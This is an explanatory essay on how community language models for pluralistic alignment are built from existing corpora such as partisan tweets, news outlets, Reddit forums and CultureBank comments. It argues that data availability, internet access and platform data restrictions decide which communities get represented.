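# How the supply of training text decides which communities get a language model

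## How a set of community models produces an answer

A community model is a language model that developers have trained further on the writing of one group of people, so that it writes roughly as members of that group do. Several research systems keep a pool of these models and consult it when a user asks about something people disagree on, such as whether a city should close more of its streets to cars. A larger general-purpose model, the main model, then uses the pool's comments to write an answer that is meant to reflect more than one outlook. But the pool can only contribute the outlooks of groups that have a model in it, and so far those have mostly been groups with a large amount of easily collected text.

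### Language models and fine-tuning

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the next word after "so long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with probability 0.33, and other words with lower probabilities. To write, the model randomly picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

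Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous corpus, or body of training text, correcting the model's parameters each time its prediction is wrong. The corpus is mostly snapshots of the web. Writers in the United States and other developed countries produced a disproportionate share of it, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and the model's output leans toward their topics and perspectives.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller corpus chosen for a purpose. For a community model, the objective is the same as in pretraining, which is to minimize the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log p(next word | preceding words), summed over the corpus. If the model gave a probability of 0.08 to a word that appears in the text, the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. At a probability of 0.44, the penalty would be about 0.8, so training adjusts the parameters to make the word more probable. Phrases that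 recur in the corpus become more likely in the output, and so can the opinions expressed with them.

How much a model takes on a community's views varies. Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) trained an older model, RoBERTa, further on left-leaning Reddit forums and tested its responses to 62 political statements before and after. Its score for social values, on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), fell from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts they measured were fairly small.

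### Three kinds of pluralism

People who ask for a "pluralistic" model may want different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three of them, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of car-free streets. In that example, residents might want many more such streets, more of them with exemptions, or no change.

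Overton pluralism means showing the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A response on car-free streets would set out all three positions. Someone has to decide which views count as reasonable, and a careless decision can produce false balance.

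Steerable pluralism means adopting a requested view. If a user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason from that priority throughout. A change in the answer is not enough, because a model given the name of a group may shift toward a stereotype of the group and away from the group's actual views.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer in the same proportion as a population does. If, hypothetically, 50% of residents favour a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% prefer the streets as they are, the model should give those answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This requires choosing a population first. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population that should be for a general product such as ChatGPT, but leave the question open.

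A model can meet one of these goals and miss another. A response that lists all three positions may not show that one has more than twice the support of another, and a model that matches the proportions perfectly will give the least common view only one time in five.

### From six corpora to one answer

Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built a system that aims at all three. They made it modular because many of the most popular models are commercial products whose parameters outsiders cannot change, and because retraining a large model each time somebody finds a neglected group is very expensive. Adding a small model to a pool takes much less computation. They estimate that six 7B models add about 10% to the computation of a 405B main model.

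For each corpus Dᵢ in a list D₁ to Dₖ, the researchers fine-tune a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, in a single pass over the text. They write this as cᵢ = NLL(c | Dᵢ), where c is the original model and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. They use LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. By default k is six, with one news corpus and one Reddit corpus for each of three political leanings (left, center and right). Feng, Park and colleagues had gathered these corpora for their study of political bias.

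In this notation, Dᵢ is only a file of text, and whether cᵢ represents a community depends on who wrote that text. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, objects that the method assumes each community model represents its population well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test.

When a question q arrives, each community model writes a comment, mᵢ = cᵢ(q). The researchers print one case in full, on taking down 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for harassment and conspiracy theories. The six comments run roughly as follows:

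1. The owners of a private platform may remove what they like, and users can judge whether the site does them any good.
2. False stories such as "Pizzagate" spread from the site, but it also offers a service and free speech, and there is a real debate to have.
3. A hosting company could cut the site off, users would find other routes, and a takedown would violate the principles of free speech.
4. The internet might become safer, but removal raises worries about censorship and could backfire by driving users somewhere more hidden.
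5. Police and social media companies have reason to act, online communities can act too, and new laws might infringe the First Amendment.
6. People have used the site for good (finding solutions in natural disasters) and for ill, and the decision belongs to the authorities, following legal procedure.

The comments are labelled only by number, so a reader cannot tell which came from the model for right-leaning news and which from the one for left-leaning Reddit. Guessing would also be hard, because all six are fairly moderate and several argue both sides.

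For an Overton answer, the main model receives the question and all the comments, and is instructed to respond to the situation with their help. In effect, it summarises several documents. According to the printed answer, a takedown could be a positive step against harmful content, but it raises concerns about free speech and the First Amendment, private platforms could moderate inconsistently, and the takedown might backfire. Most of these points are recognisable from the comments, but the answer omits the comments' mention of natural disasters and their appeal to legal procedure.

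Losses of this kind are normal. The researchers used another model, which tests whether one text implies another, and found that the final answer reflected 51% of the comments on average. Even a group with a model in the pool therefore has only about a 50% chance that its comment shows up. About a third of the answer's sentences did not follow from any comment, so the main model had added them.

A steerable answer uses one comment. The main model selects the comment that best reflects the requested attribute a, written as m = select({m₁, …, mₖ} | LLM, q, a), and bases its answer on m. A user who asked it to prioritize free speech would probably get an answer based on comment 3. A user who asked for a rural Indonesian perspective would get an answer based on whichever of the six comments was closest to that perspective.

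For a distributional answer, the main model reads the comments one at a time, and the system records how probable each possible answer is after each of them: dᵢ = LLM(q | mᵢ). The result is a weighted average,

d = Σ wᵢdᵢ,

where the weights sum to 1 and are equal by default. The dᵢ are the main model's probabilities after reading a comment. The community models supply prose, and never a distribution of their own.

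Leaving out a community can make the average wrong, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the six comments lead the main model to answer "yes, take it down" with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. With equal weights, the system's average is 3.3/6 = 0.55. Suppose also that these figures are exactly right for six equally large communities that together make up 80% of the population, and that the remaining 20% have no model and would say yes only one time in ten. The true figure is then 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the majority would say no. The error of 0.09 is the missing group's share of the population multiplied by the distance between its view and the system's average (0.2 × 0.45). Omitting a small group with ordinary views therefore does little harm, at least to the average, but omitting a large or unusual group can distort it a lot.

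In the researchers' own tests, on main models that are now long out of date, the system raised value coverage by 68.5% on average. Value coverage is the share of the values relevant to a situation that an answer mentions. The system did worse on health questions. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same community models on these questions with eight main models. In the versions tuned to follow instructions, asking for diverse perspectives gave higher value coverage than consulting the community models did, for all eight. With ChatGPT, coverage was 32% when it was asked for diverse perspectives and 18% when it consulted the community models. Shetty and colleagues take this as a sign that the comments did not cover the range of views on health.

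A single model can also produce a broad answer. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained one small model to produce many perspectives, and it beat a modular system by 19.1% in relative terms on a test of coverage. A pool still has the advantage that anyone can inspect the list of models in it.

### Where the choice of communities enters

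The steps above don't determine which communities should be on that list. Fine-tuning starts from the corpora, and the summarising, picking and averaging use only the models it produces. A group without a corpus gets no cᵢ and so no comment, however large the group is and however well the later steps work. Wu and Bodhwani write that modularity "moves the coverage problem upstream", and that later weighting cannot bring back a perspective that no component supplies.

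The remedy in *Modular Pluralism* is to add a model. The researchers fine-tuned one more model per continent on descriptions of cultural norms, and adding the Asian or the African one brought answers closer to surveys from countries on that continent. But each of these models also needed a corpus, and the researchers again used one that already existed.

Data availability therefore decides which communities get a model. A group's text has to exist, and researchers have to be able to obtain it, attribute it to the group and still have enough of it after cleaning. This selector is hidden, although nobody concealed anything. *Modular Pluralism* names its sources, describes the default pool as Western and leaves room for other definitions of community. Its limitations section says that collecting community corpora on a large scale "might be challenging", and its ethics statement warns that an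 ill-designed pool could reinforce stereotypes. But the paper doesn't explain why the default pool consists of three political leanings in two media rather than religions, age groups or regions. The six corpora were already available, and using them determined which communities the pool represented.

This seems reasonable for a first demonstration, since almost any corpora will do for testing whether the system runs. But later work inherits the selection. Shetty and colleagues applied the same models to medicine, where it is far from obvious that political leaning is the division that matters for a question such as whether to donate a kidney.

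Newer projects build their own pools but often start from a similar point. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) note in *RedditPersona* that each study currently chooses its own data and its own definition of a community. Their framework makes those choices easier to compare because it can divide the same users into communities in five different ways. But it starts with a list of Reddit forums supplied by whoever runs it, and it drops forums with few subscribers before collecting any data. For training, they kept the ten largest communities from each of the five divisions.

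*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) makes the general objection that a system can give many different answers and still rest on one fixed set of categories. It calls for public procedures for drawing the boundaries, which people can contest. For a pool of community models, that would mean starting from a population frame (a list of the groups in a population, made before looking at what text exists) and then giving reasons for including or excluding each group. Neither the default pool of 2024 nor the Reddit communities of 2026 began with such a list.

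## How existing text collections decided which communities got models

To fine-tune a model for a community, developers first have to decide which text belongs to it. The teams that built the main systems used information that already came with the text, such as which politicians an account followed, a news outlet's political rating or the forum where a comment appeared. The information they used also determined which groups could get a model. Researchers rarely say this outright, but they describe their methods in enough detail to show which groups this excluded.

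### Partisans on Twitter

In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one model on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans to see whether the models would answer survey questions roughly as each party's supporters do. They called the work a feasibility study.

They began with a 10% sample of all tweets and picked out about 1.07 million active accounts whose profiles gave a location in the United States. They had no record of these users' parties, so they inferred party from which of 930 politicians' accounts each user followed. A user who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones counted as a Democrat, and a user who followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones counted as a Republican. The researchers chose these thresholds to approximate the ratio of Democrats to Republicans on Twitter, which a Pew Research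 Center estimate put at 2.65 to 1. The rule produced 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans, or 2.53 to 1.

Together these users make up 24% of the sampled accounts, and the rest got no model. The rest include people who followed too few politicians or none, and everyone who followed politicians from both parties, as a journalist might, or a voter with a Republican governor and a Democratic senator. Excluding them suited a study of committed partisans, but it makes the model's "Republican community" a good deal narrower than Republican voters. The timing also adds some noise, because the researchers recorded who followed whom in February 2022, almost two years after the last tweet they used. If a user changed sides in between, their old tweets could have ended up in the new party's corpus.

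After dropping tweets of fewer than ten tokens, the researchers had 7,554,409 Democratic tweets and 4,759,441 Republican ones. To compare the two models fairly, they randomly discarded 37% of the Democratic tweets so that both corpora were the same size. This undid the population ratio they had deliberately reproduced, because the average Republican user now contributed two and a half times as much text as the average Democratic one.

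Balancing does little harm with two large groups, but including a small group can force a researcher to discard most of the text. Balancing k groups leaves a total of k times the size of the smallest corpus. If a third group had left 100,000 tweets, three equal corpora would have kept 300,000 tweets out of 12.4 million, or about 2%. So a researcher who wants large, equal corpora has a good reason to leave small groups out, whatever those groups might have added.

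For the test, Jiang and colleagues used a survey from April 2020 in which 3,080 American adults rated 30 people and groups, from Joe Biden to labor unions, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each item X, they gave both models a prompt such as "X is the" and generated 1,000 continuations. A classifier scored the sentiment sᵢ of each continuation as −1, 0 or 1, and the average

s(X) = (1/1000) Σ sᵢ

was the community's attitude to X. The researchers then predicted that the party with the higher average would also be the one that rated X more highly in the survey.

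This worked for 97.3% of the items on average over five runs, or about 29 of the 30. The usual miss was "White people", on whom the parties' ratings were only 5.9 points apart. A much simpler method, which searched each party's tweets for the surname or group name and averaged the sentiment of the matches, got 28 items right (93.3%). Always guessing "Democrats" would have got 21. Fine-tuning therefore got only about one more item right than a keyword search, and only with a good prompt, since its accuracy fell to 84.7% when the prompt was just the name. The models also repeated a lot of their training text. With the best prompt, 65% of the Republican model's tweets and 70% of the Democratic model's were already in the corpora.

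The test is also fairly easy, since it checks only the direction of the difference between two groups that differ on most of these items. It does not show how strongly either group feels or why. It is decent evidence that text from a large, vocal group reflects that group's likes and dislikes, but much weaker evidence about groups whose views are harder to tell apart.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as a way to query "any group of people given a sufficiently large sample" of its social media discussions or media diet. They do not say how large is sufficient, and most communities in the long tail would struggle to supply a large sample. Their own corpora held about 100 million words each. The Republican users supplied 66 usable tweets apiece. At that rate, a community of 5,000 people would have produced about 330,000 tweets, or 7% of what each party's model received,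 even if every member were active on Twitter and identifiable.

### Six corpora from two older collections

The corpora behind the default pool of *Modular Pluralism* have a longer history. The news half goes back to BIGNEWS, a collection that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, made in order to train a model that detects ideology in text. They chose 11 American outlets for their political leanings and their popularity:

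- **Left:** Daily Kos, HuffPost, CNN, The Washington Post and The New York Times
- **Center:** USA Today, the Associated Press and The Hill
- **Right:** The Washington Times, Fox News and Breitbart

From two public web archives, they gathered everything these outlets had published between January 2000 and June 2021, and kept only the articles on US politics. That left 3,689,229 articles, which they cut to 2,331,552 so that each political leaning contributed equally. Outlets within a leaning still contributed unequally. In the reduced version, the Associated Press and The Hill supply 78% of the center articles.

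Feng and colleagues took their news articles from this collection and sorted them by the ratings of AllSides, a website that classifies American media by political leaning. A model trained on the right-leaning news corpus has therefore learned from journalists at a few newsrooms, and it represents conservatives only to the extent that they think like the journalists they read. Assuming that they do may be fair for immigration or taxes, which partisan outlets cover constantly, but less so for medical questions.

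The news rule also requires a community to have its own popular national outlet. A Spanish-language daily, a Black-owned weekly or a diocesan newspaper may reflect its readers' views more accurately than Fox News reflects those of Republicans, but none of these papers is among the 11 outlets.

For the Reddit half, Feng and colleagues used lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums that two other researchers had published in 2021. They downloaded the posts through Pushshift, an archive of Reddit that academics could then search freely. The lists had no center category, so they used forums that are not about politics. This is a strange way to find centrists, because people who discuss cooking or video games may hold any political view, and the corpus only shows them talking about something else. The pool's "center Reddit" model therefore generates comments on abortion or gun control after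 extra training that was mostly on other subjects.

Feng and colleagues made the three Reddit corpora similar in size but different in leaning, to test whether the slant of training text affects the detection of hate speech and misinformation. After a classifier removed probable hate speech, each corpus had 800,000 to 950,000 entries, or roughly 33 to 47 million tokens. The researchers wrote that their framing reflects an American context and may not hold elsewhere.

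*Modular Pluralism* treated the same six experimental conditions as six communities. Nobody in this chain of work seems to have asked which communities a pluralistic system should consult. Liu and colleagues needed articles to train a classifier to recognise ideology, Feng and colleagues needed contrasting training sets, and the team that built the pool needed corpora that were ready to use. Each choice was sensible for its own purpose, and the list of communities was a by-product of those choices.

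### Continents described in English comments

The additional models in *Modular Pluralism*, one per continent, come from a different kind of source. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, wanted to record everyday customs that encyclopedias miss, including those of the long tail, and turned to comments on social media. The construction took several steps:

1. They collected 34,000 TikTok posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock", along with 720,000 English comments on them, from May 2019 to August 2023.
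2. A classifier, which they had trained on 280 examples, kept the roughly 400,000 comments that seemed to concern culture.
3. A language model turned each comment into a structured record of which group does what, in which setting.
4. Software clustered similar records within each cultural group, and the researchers dropped every cluster with fewer than five.
5. Another language model summarised each remaining cluster as a single "descriptor", with a figure for how many of the comments agreed.

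One descriptor, with an agreement of 0.8, is that Norwegians eat candy only on Saturdays. After moderation, the TikTok part contained 11,754 descriptors of 730 cultural groups.

Hashtags are uncommon on Reddit, so the researchers searched for keywords there instead. They found seven million comments, and a new classifier kept 2.6 million of them. Processing them all would have taken too much computing, so the researchers processed a random sample of 528,000, which yielded 11,236 descriptors of 1,850 groups.

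A minimum of five comments is far lower than anything in the partisan corpora, and it let in groups such as Rwandans and Alabamians that a left-right division has no category for. Shi and colleagues set aside 1,169 of the TikTok descriptors for testing, and 924 of those were based on 20 comments or fewer. Since so many of the descriptors that met the minimum had few comments, many other customs probably fell just short of it.

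The random draw on Reddit, which kept about one comment in five, made this worse. A custom with 100 relevant comments would have about 20 left and easily pass the minimum of five. A custom with 15 would have three left on average, and only about a 16% chance of keeping at least five (if each comment had an independent 20% chance of selection). A proportional cut followed by a fixed minimum removes small groups much more often than large ones, even if the researchers favour no one.

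Each CultureBank record names the group that a comment describes, which may not be the commenter's own. A comment about Norwegians may come from a Norwegian or from an exchange student who spent a term in Oslo. Shi and colleagues recommend that future collections track whose perspective each description reflects. They also note that they processed only English comments and that people tend to post about customs that surprise them. So a description enters CultureBank roughly when at least five English-speaking commenters found the same thing about a group worth mentioning, even if none of them belonged to it.

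*Modular Pluralism* sorted these descriptions by continent and fine-tuned one model on each continent's set. This mostly erased the distinctions among hundreds of groups that had been CultureBank's main strength. For example, the TikTok part has one description of the languages that Rwandans speak and another of South Africans who dislike working out sales tax, and sorting by continent puts both into the training text of a single African model. Presumably few countries had enough descriptions for a model of their own.

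The African model may not have stayed in use after the test in *Modular Pluralism*. Shetty and colleagues, who reused the culture models for their work on health questions, list models for North America, South America, Asia, Europe and Oceania, but none for Africa. Their list may be incomplete, or they may have worked without the model, and it is unclear from the two papers which is true. If they worked without it, a model meant to correct the pool's Western slant was missing from it by the following year.

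### Forums in place of individuals

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) explain that their method would ideally learn each user's preferences. They judged collecting such data on a large scale "infeasible for academic research", so they used Reddit forums as the next best option.

ComPO uses one model for all forums instead of a pool of separate models. The model receives the forum's name with each question, so it learns p(y | x, r), the probability of an answer y given a question x and a forum r. Its training data are pairs of comments on the same post. One comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than the other and still collected at least twice as many upvotes. Early comments have more time to gather votes, so a later comment that wins is a clearer sign of what the forum likes. As with a pool of separate models, ComPO can only learn the preferences of forums in its training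 data.

The researchers picked 187 forums by hand: 71 on science, 63 on politics, 37 on gender and sexuality, 11 on finance and five on history. They looked for forums that discuss similar subjects but differ in values or norms, such as one for asking liberals questions and one for asking conservatives. This is closer to a reasoned choice of communities than anything in the partisan corpora. But the researchers chose only from forums already in the archive, and the amounts of text were very uneven. The forums on gender and sexuality supplied 52% of the 1.37 million training pairs, and those on history supplied 2%.

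Including the forum's name did help. Human judges preferred ComPO's answers 46.5% of the time, against 37.1% for a model trained the same way without forum names. The gap was much wider for the conservative forum, at 50.6% against 27.6%. When the researchers gave ComPO the wrong forum name, GPT-4 judged its answers to be worse in all five subject areas. The human judgments on history were mixed, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the small amount of training data may be one reason. They leave open how much data a community needs, a figure also missing from Jiang and colleagues' condition.

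Forum votes also exclude some people. Reddit publishes only vote totals, so the researchers had to assume that everyone in a forum wants the same thing. The views of a minority that regularly loses the vote appear in the data only as examples of what the forum dislikes. The researchers also could not recruit enough members of every forum for the evaluation, and 42% of the judges were not even occasional users of the forum they were judging for.

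The archive is also closed to new text. Kumar and colleagues worked from a copy of Reddit that others had collected through Pushshift in April 2023, which they describe as the last licensed public copy. A community that formed on Reddit or moved there after that date cannot get a model from this source, however much its members write.

### Pools from 2025 and 2026

RedditPersona kept to the older pattern by training on the largest Reddit communities, but other recent projects have tried to do without posted text. Shetty and colleagues built a pool of 60 "agents", each an ordinary language model given a short written role, such as a community health worker or an environmental health activist. For each question, a stronger model picks the relevant agents. The roles cover cultures, religions, demographic groups and ideologies, and adding a group only requires someone to describe it. This method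 needs no corpus, so it doesn't guarantee that a group's own words contributed to the result.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) take another approach with CuMA, which sends questions to specialised sets of extra parameters according to demographic attributes. They tested it on collections of survey answers and of people's ratings of model responses. A group's inclusion in such a system probably depends on whether anyone has surveyed the group and recorded who its members are. The system could therefore include a community that posts very little but leave out a busy forum whose users are anonymous.

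### When convenience is a good enough reason

Starting with whatever text exists is defensible, at least in a feasibility study, because large, well-documented groups give the clearest test of a method. Jiang and colleagues needed communities whose real opinions they could look up, and the survey they used recorded party membership. If they had started with a small religious community and got poor results, they could not have told whether the method had failed or there was too little text. Without a survey of that community, they might not have known the results were poor.

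The defence is enough when the aim is to show that the method can work, but not when somebody uses the same pool to find out which views exist on a question, because the choice of communities then affects the answer and needs its own justification. The health study is a borderline case. It was fair for Shetty and colleagues to test a published system as it was, but their poor results are evidence about a pool of six partisan models and do not show how well a pool chosen for health would do. When they also tried the culture models, the coverage of values rose by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points for three main models. That result is not very informative either, since those communities were also chosen based on availability.

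The defence fails altogether for a system that answers real users. Users who ask for a range of views do not care whether the method is feasible, and they cannot see that "a range" means three American political leanings. Builders may still have to work with existing text, because collecting new text takes money and time. But they can say in a few lines which rule they followed and whom it left out. The table does this for the systems above, none of which began with a population frame.

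| System | Source of text | How the researchers inferred membership | Minimum size | Who could not enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommunityLM (Jiang and colleagues) | Tweets, January 2019 to April 2020 | Politicians the account followed | No stated figure; each party's model had 4.76 million tweets | People who followed both parties or too few politicians; people not on Twitter |
| Partisan corpora, news (Liu and colleagues; Feng and colleagues) | 11 US outlets | Political rating of the outlet | No stated figure; the outlet had to be popular | Groups without a popular national outlet in English |
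| Partisan corpora, Reddit (Feng and colleagues) | Pushshift archive | Forum's place on an existing list; non-political forums for the center | No stated figure; each corpus had at least 800,000 entries | Political groups outside the left-right division; people not on Reddit |
| Continent models (*Modular Pluralism*) | CultureBank's TikTok and Reddit comments | Group that the comment described | Five similar comments on one custom | Groups that English-speaking commenters seldom mention |
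| ComPO (Kumar and colleagues) | Reddit archive of April 2023 | Upvotes within a forum | No stated figure; choice by hand | Groups without a forum; outvoted minorities; later forums |
| RedditPersona (Ghaffari and colleagues) | Reddit forums that the operator lists | Five alternative ways of dividing users | A minimum number of subscribers, then the ten largest communities per division | Small forums and small communities |

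## Where a group's words are lost before training

The teams behind these systems could choose only from text that had already reached a website or an archive, and most of what many groups say and write never got that far. Some of it is missing because members are offline or never post in public. More is lost when researchers try to obtain, attribute and clean the text. Each step removes part of what the previous one left, so the losses multiply.

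### Getting online

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated in November that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, were online, which left about 2 billion offline (ITU, 2026). The share online was 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones.

There are smaller gaps between other parts of the population. Worldwide, 82% of urban residents use the internet, compared with 63% of rural residents, as do 79% of men and 74% of women. Among people aged 15 to 24, 86% are online, compared with 74% of everyone else. If a group were half urban and half rural, rural members would make up 43% of those online at these rates. This distortion is fairly mild, but it would probably be worse in a country where most people are still offline.

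Lack of coverage explains little of the gap in internet use, since 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Mobile broadband covers 92% of Africans, but only 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own, according to figures from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, in Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. High handset prices and limited digital skills are two of the causes. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives a somewhat higher share, 36%, for Africans who use the internet at all, perhaps partly because some people borrow a phone or go online elsewhere.

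People who get online in poorer countries also have less opportunity to write there. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual affordability target, according to ITU. A subscription in a low-income country carries 3.4 GB of data a month, compared with 20 GB in a high-income one. Text uses little data, but people who share a phone and limit their data use to save money are unlikely to write at length on forums.

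### Posting in public

Many people online read and watch without writing anything. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports a survey of 7,533 adults by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Only 49% of social media users actively posted, shared or commented, down from 61% in 2024, though Ofcom changed its survey method in between, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some of the people Ofcom interviews every year have stopped posting altogether, and others now prefer posts that disappear, such as Instagram Stories, which are hard to gather into a corpus.

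Those who do post contribute very unequal amounts. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, counted every comment on Reddit in 2021, month by month. In a typical month, about 10 million people commented. The most active 20% of them wrote 84% of the comments, and about half wrote only one.

Twitter was even more lopsided. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* studied survey respondents who had shared their account names, and found that a quarter of them produced the vast majority of tweets. The Star (2021), a Malaysian newspaper, gives the figure as 97%, which means the average member of that quarter posted about 97 times as many tweets as the average member of the rest. News sites show a similar pattern. In *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), most people who commented on news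 articles did so once or twice, and the data exclude readers who never commented.

Big communities have a further advantage, because their members write more per head. Machado and colleagues fitted a formula to forums with more than ten commenters:

C = U + 0.33 × U^1.27,

where U is the number of people who commented in a month and C is the number of comments. A forum with 100 commenters would have about 214 comments, or 2.1 each. With 100,000 commenters it would have about 839,000, or 8.4 each. The second forum has a thousand times as many people and roughly 3,900 times as many comments. So a rule that ranks communities by how much text they have favours large ones by more than their size. The extra comments come mostly from a core of heavy users, whose share of the activity rises as a forum grows, so a large corpus can still reflect rather few people.

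Much conversation also takes place where researchers cannot collect it. WhatsApp users sent 7 billion voice messages a day in 2022, according to Meta's *New Voice Message Features on WhatsApp* (2022), and the service encrypts all of them. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes small workshops in Pakistan on a chatbot for menstrual health. WhatsApp was the participants' main channel for both personal conversations and coursework. A corpus of public posts would miss most of what these women write to each other, and public posts about menstrual health probably differ from private messages because the subject is so stigmatized.

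People may also write their language regularly but not think their writing counts. *Awal* (2025), which covers a language technology project for Tamazight, a Berber language of North Africa, describes speakers who use it in family chat groups and on social media but considered their informal writing inadequate for data collection.

Some languages have few writers. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, studied Bambara, a language of Mali that many people speak and few read fluently. Ten transcribers corrected automatic transcripts of 53 hours of recorded speech. Each hour of speech took about 30 hours to correct under observation in an office, and 36 at home, where power cuts and bad connections slowed the work. Professional transcribers of English typically need three to six hours. All the transcribers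 who answered a survey had university degrees, but two thirds had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French.

This makes speech a labor-intensive substitute for posts. At 150 words a minute, matching the 100 million or so words behind each party's model in CommunityLM would take roughly 11,000 hours of talk. At 30 hours of work per hour of talk, one person would need about 170 years to transcribe it full-time.

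### Obtaining the text

Public posts are useful for training only if someone can collect them. Until 2023 academics could do so quite easily, through Pushshift, the archive behind the partisan Reddit corpora, and through Twitter's affordable research access. That year Reddit ended public access to Pushshift, and Twitter, by then called X, initially asked as much as $210,000 a month for its data, according to notes on *The post-API age of social media data access*. Few universities could afford a sample like CommunityLM's at that price.

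Other platforms have also restricted researchers' access to data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers had used to follow public posts, and that most platforms now offer researchers little or no access through an API, the interface that lets software request data. The remaining option is scraping, which means collecting pages automatically without the platform's help. Some researchers hesitate to publish work based on scraped data because they fear losing the official access they still have. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) likewise concludes that it has become steadily harder to study public conversation at scale.

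Researchers still use old copies of Pushshift. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) uses a version that covers the top 20,000 forums from 2006 to 2022, and a later version covers 40,000. Machado and colleagues counted around 200,000 forums with at least one comment in a given month. About a quarter of those had only one commenter, so many of the missing forums were hardly communities. But even the larger version leaves out more than 100,000 small forums with more than one commenter.

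It is less clear what researchers can get from Reddit in 2026, because accounts of its programme, Reddit for Researchers, conflict. *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, by Reddit's partner OpenMined, reports dozens of participants. *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (Snurb, 2025), a set of notes on a conference talk, records the speaker Ari Stillman's complaint that the promised programme had failed to materialise. Both could be true if a few dozen people have access and everyone else is waiting. Researchers at Cornell University wrote in Fast Company Middle East that Reddit left their request unanswered for months, until they found a personal connection at the company. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Reddit in August 2024 to ask about its policy.

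Paying customers have also lost access to older Reddit posts. Brandwatch (2026), a firm that sells social media monitoring, told its clients that from August 28 it would offer 13 months of Reddit history and nothing older from its previous collection. Xpoz's *Best Reddit API Alternatives in 2026* (2026) reports that developers can no longer register for the API by themselves, and that since May they have had to log in to fetch Reddit's data feeds. Xpoz sells a competing service, so it has an interest in making the official API look bad. It puts the commercial price at about $12,000 for 50 million requests, which many funded projects could afford, so the larger obstacle for them is probably getting permission.

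Large AI companies have better access to data. In 2024 Reddit agreed to license its content to Google and OpenAI. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes an earlier case in which Facebook cited privacy when it restricted researchers' data but gave private companies less restricted data for free. A company with a licence could build a pool from current posts, while a university team might have to use conversations from 2022. This seems bad for pluralism, because academics built most of the published pools and companies have no obligation to disclose which communities they chose.

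The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks" to society. Some platforms now do this through clean rooms, where researchers analyse the data on the platform's terms. Neither condition suits training a community model very well, because the project would have to count as research on a systemic risk, and the team would probably need to take the text, or a model trained on it, out of the clean room.

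Even approved access can exclude small communities. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts saw in their feeds with what the platforms' research interfaces returned. Meta's interface for Instagram leaves out accounts below a certain size, which removes national, regional and niche accounts with a lot of local influence but little global influence. Another interface excludes posts by users under 18. That rule would have removed only 0.64% of the posts in the test, from five people, but it would remove far more from a community of teenagers.

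### Working out whose text it is

Posts can form a community corpus only if someone can tell which ones come from the community. Reddit does not ask its users for their age, religion or ethnicity, and many write under pseudonyms. CommunityLM used follow lists to identify a group's posts, and the Reddit corpora used forum names. Both methods work for groups that gather around a visible account or forum, but posts from a group whose members are scattered across general forums have no such label.

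*The Structure and Dynamics of the Online MAHA-sphere* (2026) identified 36,803 Reddit users who had posted about the themes of "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), an American movement concerned with food, chronic disease and vaccines. About 70% of them appeared in a single forum, r/politics. Adding r/AskReddit, a general question forum, raised the figure to 82%, and the top 30 forums covered 95%.

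MAHA posts made up a small share of every forum the researchers measured. The highest share was 3.01%, in a small forum opposed to vaccines, and the next two were 1.57% and 1.01%. Even if a model were trained on the most MAHA-heavy forum on Reddit, about 97% of the posts it learned from would fall outside MAHA. A model trained on r/politics would likewise reflect that forum as a whole rather than its MAHA posts.

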